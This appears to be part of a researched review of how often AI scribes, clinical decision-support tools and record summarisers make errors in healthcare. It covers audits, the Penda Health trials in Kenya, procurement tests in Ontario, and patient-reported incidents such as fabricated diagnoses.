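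The clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately retracted it and chose a wrist brace, but the notes recorded the splint as applied. The clinician did mention the splint, so this isn't a fabrication in the usual sense. The same mistake in the cystitis case would be to record nitrofurantoin as prescribed after the doctor had suggested it, remembered the eGFR of 38 and switched to pivmecillinam. Both splint errors come from one consultation, so the audit shows that the failure can occur but not how common it is. A related and more frequent error was to record plans as completed. One note listed an ECG as done when nobody had yet booked it, and another turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions.

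Scribe A had errors in 21.3% of its notes, compared with 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the three because Scribe A had the advantage of receiving a transcript, which ruled out speech-recognition errors. The audit did not measure how many of the errors a clinician would have caught before signing.

### How the reviewer's instructions change the rate

The audit's most important result is about how errors are counted. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had the same model, Claude Opus 5, review the candidates again using the same notes and transcripts but different instructions.

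The reviewer's original, strict instructions were to refute a candidate "if at all defensible" and to reject it when uncertain. Paraphrases, reasonable clinical inferences, normal documentation habits and clinically unimportant errors did not count. The lenient instructions were to confirm anything a reasonable colleague would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

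| Reviewer | Candidates confirmed | Notes with at least one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

The same reviewer confirmed about eight times as many errors under lenient instructions as under strict ones. The lenient review kept every error that the strict panel had confirmed and added 889. GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under identical strict instructions. The headline figure of one note in three therefore depends on both the model and the standard used.

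The change in standard affected some kinds of error much more than others. The share of candidate errors confirmed rose from 4.3% to 88.5% for text under the wrong heading. Most reviewers would want such text moved, but it is easy to defend because the information is correct and appears in the note.

Neither rate is the true one. Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked samples without knowing the panel's verdicts. They upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw, which suggests that few of the 618 are false alarms. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be errors, so their standard seems closer to the lenient one. They accepted 45 of 46 items in total, so they may have tended to agree with anything flagged. Errors that the 12 readings missed would also go uncounted under any review standard.

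Fox and colleagues report that two scribe makers have found similar effects with their own products. In one study, the share of output flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported. In the other, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2% of the same notes. NHS England tells organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate but does not prescribe how to measure it, so a supplier could meet the requirement with a low rate that came mostly from strict instructions to the reviewer.

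### Why omissions are hard to count

Earlier audits that used human reviewers found that most errors in AI-written notes were omissions. Omissions ranged from 54% of all errors for one of two products that Biro and colleagues (2025) tested to 86% in a study of ChatGPT-4 by Kernberg and colleagues (2024). Fox and colleagues, however, found that only 23% of errors were omissions.

The strict review explains much of the difference. The panel confirmed 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabrications but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. If it had confirmed both at the same rate, omissions would have been the most common type of error. A reviewer can check whether a note invents something by searching the transcript, but to call something an omission, the reviewer must judge that it belonged in the note. The panel also rejected some omissions because the missing fact appeared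 elsewhere in the note, as happened in 10 of 40 rejections that the researchers examined.

The results are much closer when compared in the same unit. In Taylor and colleagues (2026), physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found an accidental omission in 18%. In the audit of three scribes, the figure was 15.4%.

Software is poor at finding omissions as well. In a companion study by the Composo team, LLMs compared notes with transcripts to find faulty notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing content. Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better, because an omitted fact appears only in the transcript. A check for dropped guideline conditions has to start from the guideline for the same reason. The best version of this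 method caught 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

Some omissions need a different remedy because the missing information was never in the audio recording. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated medication histories in which adding video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone.

### Ontario's procurement tests

A Canadian government audit, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), covered many more products. It examined how the province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, had approved 20 makers of AI scribes to sell to doctors and other health professionals. Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same simulated recordings, only two in all, and medical professionals from two provincial health organisations then checked the notes.

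All 20 approved products made at least one significant error:

- Nine fabricated information. Some notes included referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and others reported that there were "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six did so in both.

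The audit's summary chart shows only the six products that missed details in both tests, and the C.D. Howe Institute repeats that figure as 30% of products with incomplete notes. Including the products that missed details in only one test gives a better idea of the problem. If 11 products missed details in one test and six in both, 23 of the 40 notes, or 58%, were missing details.

The 45% figure is the share of products that fabricated something in at least one of two notes. If every note had the same independent risk of fabrication, a risk of about 26% per note would produce that figure. With only two recordings, the true risk per note could be very different.

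The bidders also produced the notes offline. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but nobody could tell whether they had run a recording several times and chosen the best note, which would have made their products look better than they were. The test results may also be out of date, because the approvals took effect in April 2025 and makers update their products often.

Accuracy had little influence on which products Supply Ontario approved. It was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 30%. The approved products averaged 12 of the 20 points for accuracy. Bidders needed 371 points overall but no minimum score on any single criterion, so a product could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight and setting minimum scores. Supply Ontario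 rejected the change in weights but accepted the minimum scores.

### From sentences to notes

By comparison with these results, the best-known figure for hallucinations in AI-written notes looks very low. Asgari and colleagues found them in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. But a clinician signs whole notes, and a note has many sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance of at least one in a 30-sentence note would be

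1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or 36%. The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, so this is a realistic length.

The real share is probably lower, because hallucinations are likely to cluster, as one mistake often leads to others. A scribe that gets a patient's sex wrong may repeat the error throughout the note, and one that treats a phone call as a visit may invent several findings. If every affected note contained three hallucinated sentences, the 191 in the audit would fit into 64 of the 450 notes, or 14%, although the rate per sentence would still be 1.47%.

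Errors show signs of clustering in both studies. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, mostly to compare prompts. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, which produced 54 hallucinations. Another experiment had 9, and one of the best had 3. Leaving out the experiment with 54 lowers the estimated chance that a 30-sentence note contains a hallucination from 36% to about 29%. In the audit of three scribes, 31% of notes had an error. If the 265 distinct errors had been spread randomly across notes, about 37% would have had one.

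The similarity between 36% and 31% is partly a coincidence, because the audit counted omissions and used a stricter review, and two of its three products worked from audio. But the calculation shows that rates of 1.47% per sentence and one in three notes can describe notes of similar quality.

The choice of unit also affects how serious omissions look. Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By that definition, 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were major, and the researchers conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true for each error, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. On average, there were nearly two major omissions for every three notes and one major hallucination for every five.

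### Comparison with notes written by physicians

Doctors also leave things out and record things that did not happen, so an AI scribe's error rate is most informative when compared with theirs. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which notes written by people had about one error and four omissions each. One of their best prompts produced 0.12 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note. The comparison is biased towards the LLM because the researchers refined their prompts on the same consultations they used for scoring. The two studies also used different reviewers, which can make counts differ several-fold.

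Reviewers found slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions in notes that the company's clinicians wrote from the transcripts than in GPT-4's notes. This is a fairer comparison, though doctors in a clinic write from memory.

Other studies are less favourable to scribes. Fox and colleagues report that Palm and colleagues (2025), who all had ties to the maker of the product they tested, found hallucinations in 31% of its notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about each note, so the figure for physicians may include many inferences that most doctors would call reasonable. But reviewers answered the same question for both sets of notes, so the difference between the percentages is more informative than either one alone.

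Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard primary care cases. Thirty raters who did not know the source of each note gave the AI scribes lower average scores than the humans on every aspect of quality. The scale they used is a weak measure. In an older study of emergency department notes, two ratings of the same note on the scale's original version had a correlation of only 0.07. Five cases are also too few to represent primary care.

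The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that AI scribes already make fewer errors than physicians. It is also too weak to show whether they make more, or how many more. The audit of three scribes included no notes written by people, so it can't be used for this comparison.

### Measured benefits

AI scribes make errors, but they save some doctors time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties. For two months, one group had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, one had Nabla, and one worked as usual. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with usual care (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). It fell by 1.7% with DAX, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

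The physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the time saved when a doctor uses one is probably greater than the averages. However, doctors may have chosen the visits where they expected a scribe to help most.

The scribes may have helped more with strain than with time. On a measure of burnout and working conditions with a 40-point range, scores improved by almost 3 points more in each scribe group than in the usual-care group. Perceived workload and exhaustion also fell, though for Nabla these changes were not statistically significant. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which can influence survey answers. According to the trial report, larger studies need to confirm these effects.

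Doctors can report saving more time than measurements show. In the Canadian programme, about three quarters of clinicians said their scribe saved them time, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. These clinicians had signed up for a free licence and used newer products than those tested in the trial, so both results could be right.

The trial did not audit the notes. Physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. A survey like this misses errors that doctors didn't notice, including any that patients might find later. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro argue that a full assessment must also count the errors that scribes prevent, since exhausted doctors make mistakes too. That would require a trial that compares patient outcomes as well as the time doctors spend on notes.

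## Studies of systems in routine clinical use

Laboratory tests and simulated consultations show what a system writes, while studies of routine use can also show what clinicians do with its output and, less often, what happens to the patients. The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years plus an internship and can diagnose and prescribe on their own. Since 2024 Penda has checked their work with AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o and that researchers have studied three times.

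### Advice on request at Penda's clinics

In the first version of AI Consult, the officer pressed a button in the patient's electronic record to send the visit notes to GPT-4o, which suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments. The software did not give the model any Kenyan guidelines.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied this version at 16 clinics from July to September 2024. Officers used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. Kenyan physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,469 of these visits, comparing the officer's first note, GPT-4o's advice and the final note.

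The physicians found hallucinations, which the study defines as fabricated or clinically inaccurate information, in 50 responses (3.4%). Their comments explain 30 of them:

- In 14 responses, GPT-4o misread a drug name or an abbreviation. It expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision".
- In eight, it contradicted the note. The study's example is a response that said there were no signs of dehydration, although the officer had recorded nothing about hydration. By the definitions that Shah and colleagues use, that is an invented finding and not a contradiction.
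- In eight, it misjudged a measurement. It flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

The oxygen error resembles leaving out a condition in a guideline, because the usual threshold is correct only at lower altitudes. A test written in standard medical English about patients near sea level would miss both this error and the misread abbreviation.

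### How aligned advice can be harmful

The physicians judged 1,455 responses (99%) to be in line with local guidelines, but found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Since they judged only 14 responses to be out of line with the guidelines, they must have judged at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful ones to be in line.

This is possible partly because the 99% combines the answers "yes" and "mostly", so a response could depart from a guideline in one respect and still pass. The guideline question also covered the whole response, which usually contained several suggestions, whereas one bad suggestion was enough to make a response potentially harmful. By contrast, the same model applied only 42% of the individual recommendations in CPGBench.

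Advice can also follow a guideline for the wrong illness. Among the 115 responses, the physicians found 37 that omitted a critical possible diagnosis and 17 that gave an incorrect one, though the most common problem was an inappropriate drug, in 54 responses. If the woman with cystitis also had a fever and pain in her side, she would probably have a kidney infection. Three days of nitrofurantoin would match NICE's table for cystitis but leave the infection badly undertreated.

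The physicians rated 78 of the 115 harmful responses as minor concerns and 37 as major ones, with one physician giving 10 of the 37 major ratings. The researchers reviewed the major cases and found that many were matters of judgement. Most were failures to object, for instance to a wrong treatment the officer had already written down, rather than new harmful proposals.

The physicians had safety concerns about the officers' own first notes more often, in 547 visits (37%). They found inappropriate drugs in 272 of these notes and missing diagnoses in 230, and rated the possible harm as severe or life-threatening in 137. So GPT-4o gave potentially harmful advice about a fifth as often as the officers wrote potentially unsafe notes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the officers, who had to question and examine the patient first, while GPT-4o commented on their notes.

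### Which advice the officers followed

The officers changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of the visits and made major changes in 13%. One officer had seen a child with a cough and abdominal pain and recorded no bowel problem. GPT-4o's output included constipation as a possible cause of the child's long-standing soiling. The officer then examined the child again, added a diagnosis and prescribed laxatives, a diet and a toilet routine.

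The officers also adopted 67 (58%) of the 115 potentially harmful recommendations, 25 fully and 42 partly. Penda's clinical quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for these patients and found no adverse outcome.

Against this, the advice reduced a risk in the officer's first note in 118 visits. The study labels this figure inconsistently. Its abstract describes all 118 risks as fully mitigated, but its main table describes them as fully or partially mitigated, and the text gives 67 fully and 51 partly. The table and text must be right, because the abstract also gives a rate of 12.1% of amended notes, which matches 67 of the 552 amended notes and not 118. (It is a coincidence that officers also adopted 67 harmful recommendations.)

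Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%), but the gap is probably smaller. The 22% is 118 of all 547 notes with a safety concern. It rises to 25% if the total includes only those 118 successes and the 362 visits in which officers kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice. A bigger problem is that an officer can "adopt" GPT-4o's approval of an existing plan by doing nothing, whereas reducing a risk means changing the plan. In most of the major cases, GPT-4o did not flag a problem with the existing plan, so the 58% probably overstates how much the advice influenced the officers.

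The 362 ignored warnings are still a large missed benefit. In a separate study, Penda's clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool when its advice did not fit their clinics, such as when it recommended tests they could not do or drugs they did not stock. Such advice may do no direct harm, but it can make clinicians less likely to read the next warning.

### Automatic alerts

Penda redesigned AI Consult in January 2025. The new version checks the record whenever an officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the drugs. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer may open, and red for a serious problem, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing. Its prompt includes a summary of relevant guidelines and details of what Penda's clinics can provide.

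*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the alerts at 15 clinics. Most of the researchers worked at Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study. Penda randomly chose half the officers at each clinic to receive alerts. For the other half, the software ran without showing alerts, so the researchers could see which ones those officers would have received. The paper's stated total is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

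A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the alerts, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main period, March and April 2025, officers with alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with alerts and 35% without, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. The treatment error rates are high partly because the physicians counted a missing follow-up plan or missing advice to the patient as a treatment error.

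The alerts had little effect at first. In February, officers with alerts left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as officers without them. Penda then sped up the software, coached the officers and showed each officer how often they left warnings unresolved compared with colleagues. The share fell to about 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% afterwards. The model, GPT-4o, was the same throughout, so nobody could have predicted this improvement from its answers alone.

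By the physicians' standard, an officer could not assume that a green result meant the treatment plan was sound. The physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with green, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red alert on treatment.

Some officers reported that the tool didn't account for exceptions to rules. One complained of red alerts for prescribing injections "even after documenting that my patient vomits everything". Being unable to keep tablets down is a standard reason to inject, so the deviation was justified. Another officer asked Penda to update the tool with Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attack and hypertensive emergencies. These are single survey comments, so they don't show how often the tool made such errors.

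Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and the reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. In three, it had failed to suggest a safer course, including for a woman who received a drug unsuitable for the first three months of pregnancy, when she was taking it. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose officer was in the group without alerts. The software had flagged the need for closer examination, but the officer was not shown the alert. The other was an infant with low oxygen, for whom the software recommended oxygen in red alerts. It is unclear whether the officer saw them, because the display was unreliable at the time.

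### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial to find out whether patients did better with the automatic version (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomised 103 officers and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Six family physicians, who did not know which officers had used the tool, decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital, a missed diagnosis and death.

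Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. Zimmerman, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of the others. The adjusted estimate is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

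The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so its result makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. However, the physicians rated the officers' work more highly when the officers had the tool. Across 2,000 notes, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan.

The trial found no improvement in compliance with specific treatment rules, though. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, officers made the right decision about antibiotics for 61 of 145 (42%) with the tool and 79 of 170 (46%) without it. With numbers this small, an effect in either direction is possible. Penda had earlier used a much simpler system, in which fixed decision trees reminded officers about some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline,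 to over 90% within a year of that system's introduction. Other improvements took place at the same time, so the rise can't be attributed to the reminders alone. But fixed rules may work better where the main problem is one well-defined recommendation that clinicians keep missing.

The six physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed 195 alerts fully and 573 partly, and rejected 232. The physicians thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of these, the officer had followed the alert fully or partly, since only 232 alerts were rejected. Acting on only part of an alert seems to have been a common problem, and counting alerts as either accepted or dismissed would hide it.

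No serious adverse event appeared to result from the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues stress that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool.

A 14-day measure can also miss benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a Penda clinician, credits an alert with prompting a child's referral. A specialist then confirmed that the child had a heart condition. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. If the child had gone home and felt no worse for two weeks, the trial would probably have recorded a success.

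### Summaries of the patient's record

Stanford's ChatEHR has a different task, since most of its summaries only need to agree with the record. Its standing instructions tell the model to use only facts in the record. Shah and colleagues checked how well this worked in a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025, the first three months after the hospital made ChatEHR widely available. The sample contained 719 summaries.

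They counted errors automatically:

1. Software cuts the summary and the patient's record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters.
2. For each piece of the summary, it finds up to 200 pieces of the record with the most similar meaning.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro decides whether those pieces support every clinically relevant fact in the piece of the summary.
4. A second prompt classifies each unsupported fact as a hallucination or an inaccuracy.

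The summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each (0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies), but half had at most one. The other half must therefore have averaged about 3.7 to 4.7, so the overall average describes few summaries well. A doctor who has checked several good summaries may not expect one with five errors.

In an earlier pilot, researchers identified the most common errors by reviewing some of them by hand. The model put events in the wrong order, confused numbers such as laboratory results, and attributed actions to the wrong person. It also misread the overall purpose of a patient's care, for example by describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. In the summary for the woman with cystitis, an error in the order of events might present last year's eGFR of 62 as her latest result. Nitrofurantoin would then wrongly look suitable, and a doctor who searched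 her record for the figure would find it there.

Gemini may label a true statement a hallucination if the supporting passage is not among the 200 pieces, which is more likely with a very long record. It can also accept a false statement as true. Shah and colleagues do not report how often clinicians agreed with Gemini's labels on these summaries.

User complaints could not replace this kind of check, because only about 5% of users rated any answers, and two thirds of their ratings were positive.

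In a preprint released in August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York found errors in Epic's IP Insights, a commercial summariser that runs inside the health record. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they studied 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters at seven hospitals. They used 35 summaries to develop and test an automated detector, which splits a summary into small units of content and flags the hallucinated ones. They then ran it on the other 671 summaries, and it flagged 11.79% of their 40,452 units.

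That works out at about 60 units per summary, seven of them flagged. This is three times the ChatEHR figure, but the detectors and the way they divide the text differ too much for a fair comparison. The Mount Sinai detector agreed with physicians on 97% of units in the final test, which covered only five summaries. If all its mistakes were false alarms, the true rate would be closer to 9%, and if they were all missed errors, closer to 15%. Yesil Science describes the flagged units as fabricated, but some may only be inaccurate.

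The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other and recent ones often matter most, so this may be less of a problem than it sounds. But the summary will omit information, such as the trimethoprim course, if it appears only in notes the tool did not use.

The researchers also had the tool regenerate 385 summaries, and only 37.9% of the new versions had the same meaning as the originals. In the rest, one version must have left out or contradicted something in the other, so what a doctor learns about a patient can depend on which version the tool produces. Even so, 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed were comfortable relying on the output with little checking.

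*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI drafts with physicians' own summaries for 100 hospital admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in them. Light editing is therefore poor evidence that a draft is accurate, and may instead be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should overrule it.

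### Guideline advice for a tumour board

*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could help a tumour board, the meeting at which specialists agree on treatment for patients with cancer. The study, at a university hospital in Mainz, Germany, gave the cases of 17 patients with head and neck tumours to two small models that run on an ordinary laptop. The prompt told the models to follow the German guideline first, then the European one, and to use the American one only as a supplement. It did not include the guidelines, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

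The board reached its own decision before it saw the models' advice, as the ethics committee required. It could then correct that decision only if the advice revealed something the board had overlooked or misjudged. This happened once, when Gemma 3 12B flagged an incidental finding on a scan that nobody had followed up.

| | Gemma 3 12B | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure | 16 of 17 patients | 10 of 17 patients |
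| Gave the board's full first-line treatment as its first choice | 6 of 17 patients | 7 of 17 patients |
| Gave only part of the board's first-line treatment | 4 of 17 patients | 8 of 17 patients |
| Board members' ratings that noted a possible hazard | 25 of 93 ratings (27%) | 14 of 83 ratings (17%) |

The percentages for hazardous advice in the last row are shares of ratings, not of patients, because several specialists rated each answer. The lower figure for gpt-oss-20b may partly reflect the seven patients for whom it gave no clear recommendation and requested more examinations, often a PET-CT scan. This avoids recommending the wrong treatment but can delay appropriate care.

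Several of the errors look like selective adherence. The models recommended additional treatment after surgery for some patients without the risk factors that call for it, and omitted it for others who had them. One answer based the case for radiotherapy only on whether the surgeon had removed the whole tumour, although the tumour's stage was reason enough. The models sometimes ignored documented earlier radiotherapy, which can limit how much more a patient can safely receive. They also invented a disease name, "pulmocarcinoma".

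Telling a model to follow a guideline therefore did not make it do so reliably. The models were never given the guideline text, so the study can't show how much of the problem came from its absence. The models were also much weaker than the best available, and their settings limited them to 4,096 tokens (a few pages) of text at a time. Even Gemma's agreement with the board in 16 of 17 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 71% to nearly 100%. Disagreement with the board is also not always an error, since more than one treatment can be reasonable.

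### Limits of reviewing records

The results of all these studies depend on how strictly the reviewers judge. Before the 2024 study, Penda's own quality team had scored 99 responses from the first version of AI Consult and found none of them unsafe. If the true rate of harmful responses had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards.

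Reviewers' own answers can also be inconsistent. In the 2024 study, they found no safety concern in 922 of the officers' first notes, but when later asked whether the advice had reduced a risk, they judged only 803 to have had no initial risk. The share of risky notes was 37% by the first question and 45% by the second.

In the study by Korom and colleagues, pairs of physicians agreed on whether a visit contained a treatment error only slightly more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.22. Random disagreement affects the ratings of both groups of officers and tends to hide a real difference, so it can't easily explain the benefit of the alerts, but a bias towards well-written notes could. The physicians saw only the notes, and officers with alerts wrote longer ones, with a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490. The largest improvement was in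 history-taking, where errors fell by 32%, but some of that fall may have occurred because officers began writing down questions they had always asked.

The 2024 study covered only visits in which an officer chose to ask for advice and selected the most detailed type of response. If officers did this mainly for difficult patients, the error rates for routine visits would be different. The reviewers looked only at the first response in each visit, although some officers asked again.

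Patient outcomes are the hardest part to observe. Korom and colleagues had follow-up information for only about 40% of patients. Among these, 3.8% of patients whose officers had alerts were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose officers had none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' later choices can also be misleading. Those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had come expecting medicine. A clinic that used return visits to measure quality could therefore reward unnecessary prescriptions.

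The trial lost track of only about 1% of its patients, but hospital admissions and deaths are so rare in primary care that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. Researchers can instead rely on treating doctors to report harm, but the doctors may not notice it. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that Stanford's 10-week pilot of AI-drafted hospital summaries found "minimal safety risk", with safety outcomes drawn from physicians' reports.

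Some large deployments have no published error rate. *Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI scribe that 198 emergency physicians in Alberta used for 22,148 sessions over eight months. The scribe transcribed speech with a version of Whisper and wrote the notes with GPT-4o. The paper reports the number of sessions, the hours of audio and a cost of less than $30 per physician per month, but not how often the notes were wrong. Alberta's health service has approved an expansion to 850 physicians and plans to assess the quality of the notes as part of it.

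## Incident reports and patient complaints

Patients have found some of the known failures in everyday care by reading their own records. Few such cases have become public, and most involve AI scribes. The evidence ranges from medical records that a journalist inspected to one sentence in a survey.

### Errors reported to Healthwatch England

Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, began looking into AI scribes after people told its local branches that the tools were putting errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, draws on an April 2026 YouGov poll of 4,039 adults and a separate opt-in survey in which 44 people described their experiences. One wrote that a summary had given them a wrong diagnosis, which they noticed because they worked in healthcare themselves. The clinic eventually corrected the error but called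 it a typo.

The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which draws on a report in the *Guardian*, gives more detail on four of the watchdog's cases:

- A patient was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", and the scribe had dropped the first word.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
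- A consultant told a patient to ask for more of their migraine drug on repeat prescription, but the summary didn't mention it.
- A scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

The first two cases are inaccuracies, the missing migraine instruction is an omission, and the Prozac instruction is a fabrication if nobody mentioned the drug. The Next Web argues that all these patients were misled by real sentences that came out slightly wrong, not by hallucinated facts, but that is true only of the inaccuracies.

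The accounts don't identify the products or include recordings, so it is impossible to tell which step failed. The speech recogniser may have missed the word "null", or the LLM may have dropped it while summarising. A better microphone might fix the first problem but not the second.

### Psychedelic mushrooms and a false diabetes diagnosis

Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let her urologist use an AI scribe at their first appointment. After surgery for kidney stones in March 2026, she read the urologist's letter to her family doctor and found a statement that she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms. Green said she had never taken mushrooms. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a record of illegal drug use could affect her claim. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) recounts the case from an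 interview Green gave to Australia's ABC.

The letter also suggested that the mushrooms might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. A doctor who believed this might have stopped looking for the real cause.

The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not determine how the mention of mushrooms got into it. She thought the error came from dictation or transcription. The case shows that a false statement reached another doctor after a consultation that used scribe software, but not whether the software mistranscribed speech or fabricated the statement.

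A case in London is better documented, because the journalist saw the records. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-20s who was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, although he didn't have diabetes. An entry in his record, labelled as generated by an AI tool called Annie, listed type 2 diabetes, probable angina from coronary artery disease, and drugs with doses. It didn't mention the severe tonsillitis that had taken him to hospital around that time.

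Annie, made by Anima Health, suggests summaries and diagnostic codes for documents that arrive at a general practice. It is not a scribe. The entry gave the document's source as "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, "Health City". That looks like text from a sample document, so Annie may have summarised something other than the patient's hospital letter. Anima did not respond to Nolan's questions.

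An NHS representative called the incident a one-off human error. A member of staff had noticed the mistakes and started correcting them, but was distracted and saved the original version, so the fabrication entered the patient's record despite human review. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at his routine blood test the next day and then looked through the record with him.

### Errors reported by Australian doctors

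Avant, an Australian organisation that defends doctors against legal claims, collected examples of AI scribe errors from doctors who attended a webinar. According to AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’*, one scribe made up an entire neurological examination, and another recorded a prescription for an oral contraceptive as being for a male patient.

Avant's *AI scribes in practice* quotes further examples. One scribe recorded breast cancer on the wrong side. Another recorded a 12-year-old patient's age as 21. A third couldn't always tell voices apart, so when the doctor mentioned being away the following week, it recorded that the patient was going on holiday.

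In another case, a letter said a patient had epilepsy because the word "not" was missing, the same kind of error as the dropped "null" in England. The letter was marked "dictated not sighted", meaning the doctor had not read it before it was sent, so the error reached the recipient.

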